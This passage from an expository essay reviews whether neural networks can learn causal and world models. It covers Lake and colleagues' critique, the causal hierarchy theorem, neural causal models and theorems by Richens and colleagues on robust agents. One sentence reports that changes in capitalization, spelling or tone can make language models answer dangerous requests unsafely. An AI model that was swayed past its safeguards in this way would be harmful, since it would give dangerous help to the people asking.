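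Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford doubted that people have intuitive theories. Most of us feel we understand how a fridge stays cold or how a crossbow works, but when asked to explain, we give only sketchy, incoherent fragments. Chater and Oaksford compared human knowledge to case law, in which judges decide each new case by extending earlier ones, and nobody ensures that the whole is consistent. Livesey, Goldwater and Colagiuri accepted that people use causal models, but pointed out that these are often wrong and resist correction, so a machine that copied human reasoning might also copy its mistakes.

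The point about errors is more a warning to engineers than an objection. The comparison with case law is harder for Lake and colleagues to answer. If people mostly extend remembered examples to new situations, it becomes hard to separate pattern recognition from model building, and a network that generalizes flexibly from examples may be more like a person than Lake and colleagues allowed. But patchy knowledge can still be causal. For example, people who can't explain how a fridge works still know that unplugging it will spoil the milk.

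Daniel Dennett and Enoch Lambert objected instead that birds, apes and octopuses also seem to have something like implicit models of their surroundings, so building models can't be all that makes human intelligence special. In their response, Lake and colleagues grouped these objections as a disagreement about how coherent the mind's theories are, with critics again on both sides. They described their goal as models that "support explanation and understanding, prediction and planning, and flexible generalization". That description leaves room for constraints and rough qualitative knowledge, even though the article's main examples were simulations and drawing programs.

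Leyla Roskan Çağlar and Stephen José Hanson argued that neural networks already build models, though only implicitly. They reported that the learning curve of deep networks differs in shape from that of single-layer networks and also fits human learning, and that the inner layers of deep networks form something like a prototype of each category. This is weak evidence for causal models, because a prototype of a cat contains no information about what causes what, and quite different mechanisms could produce a similar learning curve. Lake and colleagues agreed in principle that many kinds of system, "including deep learning", might be able to build models.

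### Learning from other people

Several commentators wanted to add to the list, proposing emotion, curiosity, having a body or learning from others. Learning from others had the most direct evidence. Michael Henry Tessler, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank paid 20 people online to play Frostbite for five minutes. Half first read a short description of how the game works, adapted from the 2017 article. These players averaged 2,440 points, against 1,333 for the rest. The best score with instructions was 7,720, reached after two minutes of play, and the best without was 3,530, reached after about four.

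With ten people in each group, the exact size of the difference is uncertain. Still, Frostbite players without instructions scored less than two-fifths of what Ullman scored in about the same time after watching an expert. Some of the speed that Lake and colleagues attributed to people's ability to build models may therefore have come from being shown what to do.

Jennifer Clegg and Kathleen Corriveau added that culture affects even the early abilities. Children in the United States, China and Iran all come to understand that other people can hold false beliefs, but at very different ages. Lake and colleagues welcomed these suggestions and said they had never meant their list to be complete.

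### A prediction about ordinary networks

Lake and colleagues were neutral about origins only up to a point. In their response, they predicted that genuine intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and compositionality are "unlikely to emerge from gradient-based learning in a relatively generic neural network". This prediction clearly separates them from Hansen and colleagues, but less clearly from Botvinick and colleagues, who would build in some general structure.

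A single network with a general-purpose design and ordinary training could count heavily against the argument if it passed the physics tests that the article proposed, judged whether someone is helping from what the people involved want and believe, and handled familiar parts in arrangements absent from its training data. Evidence of matching representations inside the network would strengthen the case.

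Evidence for the argument is harder to get than evidence against it. One network's failure is weak evidence, because a larger network might succeed a year later. Failures that persisted as networks and datasets grew would be stronger evidence, particularly if a network with built-in objects or causal structure passed the same tests after the same training.

The prediction's phrase "relatively generic" clearly excludes BPL, but it is less clear whether it excludes a network that assumes the world is made of objects. Researchers could use the word "genuine" to dismiss any success as imitation, unless they agree on the tests beforehand. The prediction also sets no limit on the amount of data, so a network could refute it even if it needed far more data than people do.

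Language models are hard to test the prediction on for a related reason. They learn from text written by people who already understand objects and minds. If a model picks up intuitive physics from this text, the prediction is false as worded, because intuitive physics has emerged from gradient-based learning. But this would tell us little about whether infants need start-up software, since they don't learn from text.

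### The authors' later positions

*Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) took up the 2017 programme with the new aim of building "thought partners". These are systems that understand their users, that users can understand, and that share an accurate picture of the world with them. A good programming partner, for example, would suggest code and also work out what the programmer is trying to achieve and what they don't know. Tenenbaum is the only one of the paper's 13 authors who also co-wrote the 2017 critique.

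Collins and colleagues argue that scaling up language models has produced systems that mimic human behaviour without robustly reasoning about the world or other minds. They would rather engineer these abilities explicitly than leave them as "emergent and potentially brittle properties". In their design, the system keeps structured models of the user, the task and the world, often written as probabilistic programs, and updates them as evidence comes in. Their toolkit again includes causality, physical knowledge, theory of mind and learning-to-learn, with language models as one component among several.

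This is an argument about design, and Collins and colleagues do not test whether a language model could acquire the same models by itself. Some of their examples are out of date. They described programming assistants as often unreliable, and GitHub Copilot as specializing in suggestions within a line of code, whereas AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such progress does less to weaken their case for systems that people can understand, because a doctor may want to inspect the assumptions behind a diagnosis even if the system is usually right.

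Lake's own position had moved further by 2025. Griffiths and colleagues, with Lake as one of five equal authors, argue that neural networks now match people reasonably well on three abilities that researchers had long taken as signs of symbolic thought: compositionality, productivity (handling structures never met before) and human-like inductive biases (the assumptions that guide a learner when data are scarce). About 67% of the sentences that the early language model GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Small networks trained by meta-learning have inferred and combined rules much as people do, and have departed from strict logic in some of the same ways. A gap in compositionality remains, but Griffiths and colleagues call it "smaller than ever before".

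Their explanation is close to what Hansen and colleagues had hoped for. New network designs alone were not enough, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalize systematically. Scale helped, and so did meta-learning, or learning-to-learn, which includes language models' ability to learn a new task from a few examples in their input. Lake and colleagues had included learning-to-learn in their 2017 list, so they had identified an ingredient that mattered but underestimated how far ordinary training could develop it.

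The compositionality part of their prediction therefore looks wrong, or at least much weaker than it did in 2017. A defender could reply that transformers, the networks behind language models, are not entirely generic. Griffiths and colleagues note that information at one position in a text can direct the network's attention to another position, which resembles how a conventional computer looks things up in memory. They also stress that the training data come from symbolic systems such as grammar and programming languages.

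Other parts of the original criticism have held up better. Language models learn from trillions of words, while a person needs about 10 million to 100 million, and models trained on human amounts of text are far less impressive. Some brittleness also remains. In 2017 George reported that just changing the brightness of the screen badly damaged the DQN's play in the game Breakout. Language models are much more robust, but Griffiths and colleagues report that changes in capitalization, spelling or tone can still lead them to give unsafe answers to dangerous requests. As for causal models, none of the three abilities Griffiths and colleagues discuss requires a network to tell causes from correlations.

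## Mathematical results on what can be learned from data

Lake and colleagues doubted that gradient descent would produce causal models, but they had no proof. In January 2018, Pearl gave a more formal reason for doubt. He wrote that nearly all machine learning systems adjust their parameters to fit a stream of observations, and that no system can answer questions about interventions from observations alone. For example, a shop owner can't tell from sales records alone what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, even if its prices have doubled before. The earlier rise may have come just after a rival closed, and customers may react differently while a rival is open.

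Some researchers objected that deep learning is more than curve fitting, since engineers try to keep networks from fitting their training data too closely. Pearl answered that whatever its objective, a system stays at the level of association if it optimizes "some property of the observed data" and refers to nothing outside the data. If he is right, neither a larger network nor more records would move it beyond that level.

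### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues later proved a general version of this claim, the causal hierarchy theorem. It states that for almost every structural causal model, knowing everything about the model at one of the three levels, with no sampling error, is not enough to answer every question at a higher level. Some other model matches the true one perfectly at the lower level but differs from it at the higher level. If no such model exists, the higher level "collapses" into the lower one, and lower-level data can answer every higher-level question. The models for which this happens have measure zero, so the probability of drawing one at random from a smooth distribution is zero.

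Two small examples with fair coins show how this happens. In the first, U is a coin that comes up 1 or 0, and there are two candidate models:

- X = U and Y = U, so the coin sets both variables.
- X = U and Y = X, so the coin sets X, and X sets Y.

In both models, X and Y are always equal, and both are 1 half the time. No number of observations can distinguish the models, but the intervention do(X = 1) can. Under this intervention, Y is still 1 with probability 0.5 if Y = U, but is always 1 if Y = X. A network trained on a billion observations would learn to predict Y perfectly from X, but if Y = U, its predictions would be wrong half the time once somebody set X by hand.

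The second example separates interventions from counterfactuals, and is nearly the same as one that Bareinboim and colleagues use. X is a coin toss that decides whether a patient gets a treatment, U is a second, independent toss, and Y = 1 means the patient survives. In one model, Y = U, whatever X is. In the other, Y = X xor U, which is 1 only when X and U differ. In both models, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones survive, so a perfect experiment would find that the treatment has no effect on the survival rate.

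Suppose a patient got the treatment and died, so that X = 1 and Y = 0. Whether she would have survived without it depends on the model. If Y = U, her U must have been 0, and she would have died anyway. If Y = X xor U, her U must have been 1, so without the treatment Y would have been 0 xor 1 = 1, and she would have survived. In this second model, the treatment determines whether each patient lives, but it saves as many patients as it kills, so the experiment shows no overall effect.

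There are exceptions between the upper two levels. If experiments show that Y always takes whatever value we give X, as in the model with Y = X, then every counterfactual follows, because nothing else affects Y. There are no exceptions between the lower two levels, because for any structural causal model, some other model produces the same observations but responds differently to an intervention. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, reached a similar conclusion with different mathematics. They proved that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, which in topology means a negligible set.

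Data on more variables sometimes contain clues to the direction of the arrows, but not always. Suppose that X is a fair coin, Z copies X with a 10% chance of error, and Y copies Z with a 10% chance of error. A chain that runs the other way, from Y to Z to X, produces exactly the same data. In both chains, X gives no further information about Y once we know Z. Yet under do(X = 1), the chance that Y equals 1 is 0.82 in the first chain and 0.5 in the second.

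### What the theorem leaves open

Despite the theorem, observations can still rule out some answers to causal questions. Suppose the records of the 1,000 people in the exercise example omit age. They show that 410 of the 500 people who exercise are healthy, but not how many of the other 500 would be healthy if they exercised. If everyone exercised, anywhere from 410 to 910 people would therefore be healthy. By the same reasoning, if nobody exercised, the number would be between 240 and 740. The effect of exercise therefore lies between −0.33 and 0.67. That range includes the true effect, 0.1, but more records of the same kind would never narrow it.

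The theorem also applies to any learner, whether a neural network, a statistician or a child, because it concerns what the data determine. If people learn about causes where a network doesn't, they must have something besides passive observations. At the least, they can act on the world and see what happens, and they start with assumptions about how it works. Bareinboim and colleagues emphasize that their result is not a general argument against causal inference. An analyst who can draw the causal graph can often calculate an effect from observations alone. Even without the graph, an analyst who assumes that independences in the data are not coincidences can often recover some of its arrows.

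Pearl was right about the limits of purely observational data, but by 2018 some deep learning systems were not limited to such data. Whether his argument applies to a particular system depends on that system's data and built-in assumptions. It applies well to an image classifier trained on a fixed set of photographs, but poorly to the DQN, which chose its own moves in Frostbite and observed the results. Language models are less clear-cut, because the text they learn from may describe interventions and their outcomes.

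### Neural causal models

A large enough neural network can approximate any function to any accuracy. But Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Causal-Neural Connection* that a network able to represent the true causal model cannot necessarily learn it from data.

A neural causal model is a structural causal model in which each equation is a neural network. The network for a variable takes as input the values of its direct causes and random numbers between 0 and 1 that represent all other influences on it. If two variables have a hidden common cause, their networks share one of these random numbers. An intervention replaces a variable's network with a constant.

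Xia and colleagues proved that for any structural causal model, some neural causal model matches it at all three levels. They then proved that training on observations will almost never identify that model, because other settings of the weights fit the observations equally well but respond differently to interventions. In the first coin example, one neural causal model could have a Y network that copies X, and another could have a Y network that copies the coin. Both would have zero error on the data, so the training error would not lead gradient descent to the correct one.

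If somebody supplies the causal graph, the situation improves. The graph limits which inputs each network receives, and this can be enough to fix the answer. Xia and colleagues' procedure for finding out whether it is enough works as follows:

1. Build a neural causal model with the connections in the graph.
2. Train one copy to fit the data while making the effect in question as large as possible.
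3. Train a second copy to fit the data while making the effect as small as possible.
4. Compare the two effects. If they agree to within a small threshold, accept the answer. If they don't, report that the data and the graph leave the effect undetermined.

Each copy is trained both to fit the data and to push the effect up or down, and these goals can conflict. In the experiments, the weight on the second goal therefore fell from 1 to 0.001 over the course of training, so that fitting the data came to matter most. In the exercise example with age recorded, both copies should end up near 0.1. If the records omit age and the graph shows a hidden common cause, one copy could reach 0.67 and the other −0.33 while both fit the data perfectly.

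Xia and colleagues proved that with unlimited data and perfect training, this procedure accepts an effect exactly when it is identifiable, and then returns the correct value. In principle, gradient descent can therefore do the same job as the do-calculus, Pearl's set of symbolic rules for deriving the effects of interventions from a graph. They also tested the procedure on data from eight small models, four with an identifiable effect and four without. The gap between the copies grew quickly and stayed wide in the unidentifiable cases, while in the identifiable cases it closed slowly over 3,000 rounds of training.

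In the four identifiable cases, an ordinary generative model learned the same data without the graph, for comparison. With more samples, it fitted the observations better, but it got the effect right in only one case, where observing X and setting X give the same answer. The neural causal model was about as accurate as a leading statistical method designed for estimating such effects.

These are very small problems, and the guarantee covers only what follows from the graph. If the graph is wrong, the two copies can give the same wrong answer. Suppose the records do include age, but an analyst mislabels it as fitness and draws an arrow to it from exercise. Both copies would then give an effect of 0.34 instead of 0.1, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the mistake. Neural causal models therefore show that ordinary training can do causal inference once the learner has the right assumptions.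 They do not show that training can find those assumptions. Other systems that combine networks with causal graphs also need a source for the graph.

### Why robust agents need causal knowledge

The results so far concern what a learner can't learn from observations. Other results show what a learner must have learned if it performs well.

Pearl had also claimed that a system needs a causal model to cope with changed conditions. Earlier theory supported him, but only for learners that express all their assumptions as a causal graph. Neural networks have other built-in tendencies that might help them generalize, and nobody knew whether these could be enough without a causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that under certain conditions, any agent that copes with enough distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of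 its environment.

Their agent makes a decision, perhaps after observing part of its environment, and receives a score called its utility. Its regret is the gap between its average utility and the best possible average. The shifts are interventions that fix a variable or change its value by a rule, such as adding 2 or swapping yes and no. The theorem requires the following:

- The agent has low regret under all such shifts, and under random mixtures of them, for every variable in the environment. This includes variables the agent can't observe.
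- Its decision doesn't affect the environment variables that its utility depends on. A weather forecast meets this condition, but steering a car doesn't.
- No single way of deciding is best in every possible environment.

The theorem assumes that the agent is told which shift has occurred. This assumption makes the theorem stronger, because coping with a shift is easier when the agent knows what it is, and any knowledge needed for the easier task is also needed for the harder one.

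The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's choices. In the exercise example, suppose an agent bets on whether a randomly chosen person is healthy and gets one point for a correct bet. It is told what has been done to the population but nothing about the person. We know the scoring rule, and we see only the agent's bets.

1. Tell the agent that everyone has been made to exercise. The true share of healthy people is then 0.7, so a good agent bets on "healthy".
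2. Offer a mixture instead. With probability q, everyone has been made to exercise, and otherwise an epidemic has made everyone ill. The chance that the person is healthy is now 0.7q.
3. Lower q gradually from 1. The best bet changes to "unhealthy" when 0.7q falls below 0.5, which happens at q = 0.714.
4. Work backwards. Since the agent switched at 0.714, it must have put the share of healthy people under compulsory exercise at 0.5 / 0.714 = 0.7.

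If nobody exercises, the true share is 0.6 and the agent switches at 0.833. The two switching points therefore show that exercise raises the chance of good health by 0.1, even though nobody asked the agent about the effect of exercise.

The same method recovers the arrows. Fixing both age and exercise gives the four health rates in the original table, such as 0.9 for young people who exercise and 0.8 for those who don't. If we make everyone young but leave exercise alone, the switching point implies a health rate of 0.88, which is possible only if 80% of people exercise. When everyone is old, the same calculation gives 20%, so age affects exercise. If we instead set exercise and work out the share of young people, we get one half either way, so exercise doesn't affect age. Richens and Everitt's general proof also starts from the variables that directly affect the utility and works back to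 their causes.

An agent that had learned only associations would reveal this through its bets. It would expect 82% of people to be healthy if everyone exercised and 48% if nobody did. Told that nobody exercises, it would bet on "unhealthy" and be right 40% of the time, whereas a bet on "healthy" would be right 60% of the time. An agent with a smaller error would lose far fewer points. If it put the share at 0.58 instead of 0.6, it would choose the wrong bet only for a narrow range of q and lose at most about 0.03 points per bet on average. The theorem therefore guarantees only an approximate model when the agent has some regret. For small regret, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and the recipe may miss weak causal links.

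Richens and Everitt also proved a converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to choose well under these shifts. They tested the recovery method in 1,000 simulated random environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables.

The theorem's conclusion goes well beyond its assumption, although the two overlap. The theorem assumes an agent that responds correctly to interventions such as "everyone has been made to exercise", so some causal knowledge is to be expected. But the agent's decisions serve only a single utility, and they still determine all the causal relations among the variables that lead to it, including hidden ones. For example, a sequence of bets on health can reveal whether age affects exercise, which one wouldn't expect.

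The condition on robustness is a more serious limitation. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment, and who must judge their risks without trial and error. To do this well, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. But neither doctors nor current AI systems do well under every possible change to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would have learned a less complete causal model, though they don't prove how much it would have to know. The theorem also excludes most control tasks, because actions in them change the environment, but Richens and Everitt think the proof would extend to these cases.

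Even where the theorem applies, "learned a causal model" means only that the agent's choices across all the shifts contain the same information as the model, so one could work out the model from the agent's behaviour. A huge table listing the best bet for every shift would satisfy this definition, although it contains nothing that looks like a graph. The theorem does not show how the agent stores or uses that information.

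Richens and Everitt's result also makes the causal hierarchy theorem more relevant to engineering. If robust behaviour requires a causal model and the training data don't determine one, no choice of network or training method can guarantee robust behaviour. Richens and Everitt point out that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but that it still can't learn one if the data are insufficient.

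### Agents that reach many-step goals

The 2024 theorem does not cover agents whose actions change their environment, such as robots and game players. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for such agents in *General agents contain world models*. Whether agents need world models is an old question in robotics. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need explicit internal models, because the world is its own best model. Model-free reinforcement learning follows the same approach. If it could produce agents that handle many different goals, it would avoid the difficulty of modelling the world.

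In the 2025 theorem, the environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can always see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Its input includes a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between two such sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent's chance of reaching each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

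Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's choices then determine every transition probability P to within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time, the formula gives these limits on the error:

| Steps in the longest goals (n) | At least 90% as successful as the best agent | At least 50% as successful |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
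| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

An agent that pursues longer goals therefore needs a more accurate world model, even if it fails quite often. The formula allows larger relative errors for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, an agent in the middle row of the table that is 90% as successful as the best could be off by almost 0.005, nearly five times the true value, so an agent can be good at its goals and know very little about unusual outcomes.

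As in the 2024 proof, the method is to offer the agent choices and see where it switches. Suppose we want to know how often a door opens when a robot pushes it. We might give the robot 100 pushes and let it choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most k times or more than k times. If the true probability is 0.7, a good robot will choose "more than k" when k is 60 and "at most k" when k is 80, switching near 70. With more pushes, the switch gives a more precise estimate of the probability. Richens and colleagues note that the proof needs only a small set of simple either-or goals like these.

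They also proved that the result fails for agents that only pursue immediate outcomes. Such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices setting any limit on the transition probabilities. Its preference for one action over another shows which is more likely to succeed, but the preference would be the same whether the chances were 0.2 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.8.

At least for games that meet its conditions, the 2025 theorem supports Lake and colleagues' view that the flexibility to pursue new goals, as in the Frostbite Challenge, depends on a model of the game. An agent that handled enough long goals in such a game would have to contain a model of the game's dynamics. But the theorem also weakens the case for building the model in, because it applies however the agent was trained. If model-free training ever produced an agent this flexible, that agent would have acquired a world model during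 training. The theorem does not cover the DQN, which has one fixed goal.

Real agents don't meet the conditions exactly. An agent that is good on the whole may fail completely at a few goals. Its worst failure rate is then 1, and the formula sets no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour and varied how much experience the agents had. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error was smaller for agents that could handle longer goals, and it shrank at roughly the rate the formula predicts. This is encouraging, but the environment was far smaller than a hospital or a computer network, and all its states were fully visible.

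Full visibility is probably the least realistic condition. A household robot can't see inside closed cupboards, and a program negotiating a contract can't see the other side's intentions. Richens and colleagues said it was unclear what such an agent would have to learn about what it can't see. Later papers on this problem include *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which concerns robust decisions under uncertainty.

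Engineers have started to cite the theorem as a reason to train world models deliberately. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict how an agent's digital environment will respond to its actions. It cites a 2025 proof that general agents must have learned a world model, and calls world modelling a crucial missing piece in research on language-model agents. These two points are in some tension, because if today's agents were general enough for the theorem to apply, they would already contain such a model. Either they don't meet the theorem's conditions, or a separate model is useful for practical reasons, such as letting engineers test an agent without a real environment. The theorem doesn't show which explanation is right, because it establishes that the information is present in an agent's choices, not that the agent plans with it.

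A world model in this sense may also fall short of a full causal model. Suppose that an agent receives an hourly report on whether it is raining and whether the road is wet. To plan for any goal, it needs to know how likely each combination is in the next hour, given the current one and its own action. It doesn't need to know whether rain wets the road or a wet road brings rain, since either can produce the same hourly probabilities. The difference matters only if something changes the environment, such as a new roof over the road. An agent that believed wet roads brought rain would then expect less rain. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than taking on new goals. An agent could therefore master every new goal that Lake and colleagues proposed for Frostbite and still fail to adapt if the game's rules changed.

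## Neural networks joined to explicit causal models

A network that learns only from observations has to get its causal assumptions from somewhere else. In one approach, an analyst draws the causal graph and networks learn the equations. In another, a network has to find the causal variables in images or other raw data, using assumptions about how the world changes. Other networks infer the graph, or the size of an effect, from a table of data, often after training on artificial examples. Lake and colleagues had hoped that engineers would join networks to causal models in ways like these.

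### Networks as the equations of a known graph

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) presents structural causal models that include whole images as variables. The analyst supplies a causal graph and a dataset that records every variable in it. As in a neural causal model, a network learns the equation for each variable. Training adjusts the networks to make the recorded data as probable as possible. The trained model can generate new cases, predict the effects of interventions and answer counterfactual questions about a particular image.

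Counterfactuals are the hard part, because the model must recover the random term from what actually happened. In Pearl's example, Y = X + u, so subtracting X from Y gives u. But an ordinary network that turns random numbers into pictures can draw a thicker 5, not a thicker version of one particular 5, because there is no easy way to find the random numbers that would have produced that picture.

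Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker used a normalizing flow, a chain of simple reversible functions, for single numbers such as the thickness of a stroke. Running the chain backwards gives the random term exactly. This takes a lot of computation for images, because every step has to handle as many numbers as there are pixels, so they trained a second network, called an encoder, to estimate a short list of random numbers that captures an image's main features. A further random term holds any detail the main network does not reproduce.

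They tested the method on handwritten digits, which they had altered so that thicker digits were also brighter. In this artificial world, a digit of thickness t has

brightness = 64 + 191 × σ(0.5u + 2t − 5),

where u is a random term with an average of zero, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The networks had to learn this relation from examples. Suppose one image shows a 5 with a thickness of 2.5 and a brightness of 183. What would it have looked like with a thickness of 1.5?

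1. Infer the random terms. Running the brightness network backwards gives u = 1, so this digit is brighter than usual for its thickness. The encoder estimates the random numbers behind its shape.
2. Change the cause by setting the thickness to 1.5, and keep the random terms as they were.
3. Recompute. The new brightness is 64 + 191 × σ(−1.5), or about 99. The image network then draws the digit twice from the same shape, once with the old thickness and brightness and once with the new ones. The model adds the difference between the two drawings to the original image, pixel by pixel.

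A typical digit of thickness 1.5 has a brightness of 87, so this 5 would still have been unusually bright. It would also have kept its small irregularities, because the model adds only the difference to the original.

Since the researchers had written the equations, they could compare the model's counterfactuals with the true ones. When they asked for digits thickened by 2, the average error per pixel was 17.6 on a scale that runs to 255. A model without the arrow from thickness to brightness made the strokes thicker but no brighter, and its error was 31.8. A model that connected the image to neither variable left the digit unchanged, with an error of 41.6.

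The model without the arrow nevertheless fitted the recorded data better overall. Its estimated log-probability for an image with its measurements was −5,527, compared with −5,693 for the full model. Both figures are lower bounds, so the comparison is approximate. Anyone choosing between the models by this measure would have picked the one with nearly twice the counterfactual error.

Pawlowski and colleagues also modelled brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large medical database, with a graph that linked each scan to the person's age, sex, brain volume and the volume of the ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities. When they asked how a brain would look if the person were older, the model enlarged the ventricles, shrank the brain and kept the individual pattern of folds. These changes are plausible, but nobody can check them directly, because the same person can't be scanned at two ages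 at once. The researchers suggest using a second scan some years later as an approximate test.

The method fails if the graph is wrong or leaves out a confounder. For counterfactuals, even a correct graph may not be enough. In the earlier treatment example, we can recover U exactly whether Y = U or Y = X xor U, but the two models give different counterfactuals. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (2022) points out that deep structural causal models have this problem even when there are no hidden confounders. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey, notes that several later papers stressed reversibility, which makes it possible to compute a counterfactual but doesn't ensure that the answer is correct.

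A further assumption can give a unique answer in some cases. If a larger random term always means a brighter digit, then a digit brighter than 84% of others of its thickness must keep that rank when the thickness changes, which determines its new brightness. No comparably simple rule exists for whole images. Because the limit is mathematical, it also applies to the much larger image generators of 2026.

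### Finding the variables in raw data

Pawlowski and colleagues' networks received measurements of thickness and brightness along with each image. A robot's camera supplies only pixels, and a single pixel is rarely useful as a causal variable. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) describe the task of discovering both the causal variables and the relations between them. They treat an image as G(S₁, …, Sₙ), where the S's are the unknown causal variables and G is an unknown function that turns them into pixels. A causal representation learning system takes in the images and should output the variables, preferably with a causal model that connects them.

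It isn't always clear which variables a causal model should use, or which way causation runs between them. Lange and Kording (2025) point out in *Causality in the human niche* that researchers do not even agree on whether an object's category causes its appearance in an image or the reverse.

An objective that rewards only a good fit to the images won't pick out causal variables, so a system needs another signal. Schölkopf and colleagues propose using changes in the world. Their "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis is that a small change in conditions usually alters only one or a few causal mechanisms. For example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland are at different altitudes, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature may differ a lot between the countries. But altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both, because the physics is the same. A model that runs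 from altitude to temperature therefore needs only a new distribution of altitudes when it is applied to the other country, while a model that runs from temperature to altitude needs both a new distribution of temperatures and a new relationship between temperature and altitude.

The idea also applies to pixels. If a robot's finger pushes a cube, thousands of pixels change, but only the positions of the finger and the cube do. The system should therefore prefer variables that can describe a change with few values.

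Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, had already turned this preference into a training objective. They began with two variables, A and B, where A causes B and each has ten possible values. One model stores the probabilities of A, and the probabilities of B for each value of A. The other stores the probabilities of B, and the probabilities of A for each value of B. Each model has 99 free parameters, 9 for the supposed cause and 90 for the supposed effect, and both fit the training data equally well.

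Then the distribution of A changes, while B continues to respond to A as before. The correct model has to relearn only the 9 numbers for A. The reversed model has to relearn all 99, because both the distribution of B and the probabilities of A given B depend on how common each value of A is. The correct model should therefore adapt from fewer examples, and it did in the experiment, which covered 10,000 combinations of training data and changes. Its advantage was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples and eventually disappeared.

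The meta-transfer objective measures how well each model predicts the new data while still adapting to them. The system also stores an adjustable probability that A causes B, which starts at 0.5. If the correct model, in which A causes B, makes the new data nine times as probable as the reversed model does, the probability given those data is 0.9, and gradient descent moves the stored value a step from 0.5 towards 0.9. After fewer than 500 such steps, the stored value converged to 1.

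This works well only if the change affects the cause. If B's response to A changes instead, the correct model has to relearn 90 numbers and the reversed one 99, so they adapt at nearly the same speed. The learner didn't need to know what had changed, but the researchers had chosen a change that would help it identify the causal direction.

To test whether the objective could also find variables, Bengio and colleagues hid A and B from the learner and showed it only two mixtures of them, equivalent to rotating the axes of a chart by 45 degrees. The encoder had one adjustable number, the angle by which to rotate the axes back. Training on the meta-transfer objective found a correct angle. They describe this as the simplest possible encoder, and it is far simpler than a network that has to find objects in a photograph.

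Without some assumption about changes, no encoder could be sure of finding the right variables. For example, if a ball's horizontal and vertical positions are independent and follow the same bell curve, then its positions along two diagonal axes are also independent and follow that same curve. A suitable function G will draw exactly the same pictures from either pair, so we couldn't tell from any number of pictures which pair is right. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Locatello and others for the general point that nobody can identify such variables without assumptions.

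An intervention can help us choose between the two descriptions, but only if we assume that it altered a single variable. A sideways push on the ball changes one number in the original description and two in the diagonal one, so this assumption favours the horizontal and vertical positions. By the same reasoning, a diagonal push would favour the diagonal axes.

Lange and Kording doubt that structural causal models are the right target for a system that has to deal with everyday objects. People who know what they can do with a cup readily guess what they can do with a bowl, and such analogies are awkward to express as a graph with a fixed set of variables. They wrote in 2025 that importing these models into machine learning had not yet brought advances in certain critical areas where people excel. Their argument supports Lake and colleagues' call for reusable concepts, but it also suggests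 that a causal graph alone cannot provide them.

### Inferring the graph from interventions

Scientists often know a system's variables but not the causal links between them. A biologist may be able to measure eleven proteins in a cell without knowing which ones regulate which. Causal discovery then means choosing among the possible graphs of those links, and there are about 784 billion graphs for only eight variables if the links can't form a loop.

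Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions*, replaced the search through separate graphs with a table of probabilities, one for each possible arrow, which gradient descent can adjust. Their method, SDI, uses observations and data from interventions, but it doesn't need to know which variable each intervention affected. In real settings, other people or machines may have caused the change. SDI repeats three phases:

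1. It draws graphs at random according to the current arrow probabilities and trains one network per variable to predict that variable from its direct causes in the sampled graph, using observations only.
2. Someone intervenes on one variable. SDI takes the variable that its networks now predict worst to be the target. It then checks how well various graphs predict all the other variables.
3. It raises the probabilities of arrows that appeared in the successful graphs and lowers the others.

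Suppose the exercise data come from a town that suddenly makes everyone exercise. The network that predicts exercise then does badly, which identifies exercise as the variable that was changed. A graph with an arrow from exercise to age would wrongly predict a change in people's ages, so that arrow becomes less probable.

SDI identified the target of an intervention correctly 95% of the time with three variables and 71% with eight. It recovered several types of 13-variable graph without error, including a chain and a tree-like graph, but made seven errors on a 13-variable graph with all 78 possible arrows. Larger and denser graphs were harder to recover. The method assumed that the data recorded every variable and that each intervention targeted only one, and it had to train new networks for every new system.

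### Training on simulated systems

*Learning to Induce Causal Structure* (Ke, Chiappa and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for retraining by introducing a network called CSIvA. A simulator draws a random causal graph, gives it random equations and generates a table of records, some of them under interventions. CSIvA takes the whole table as input and predicts, for each pair of variables, whether there is an arrow between them. Since the simulator chose the graph, the correct answer is known, and gradient descent can reduce the prediction error. After training on many simulated systems, CSIvA can predict graphs for systems it has never encountered without changing its weights.

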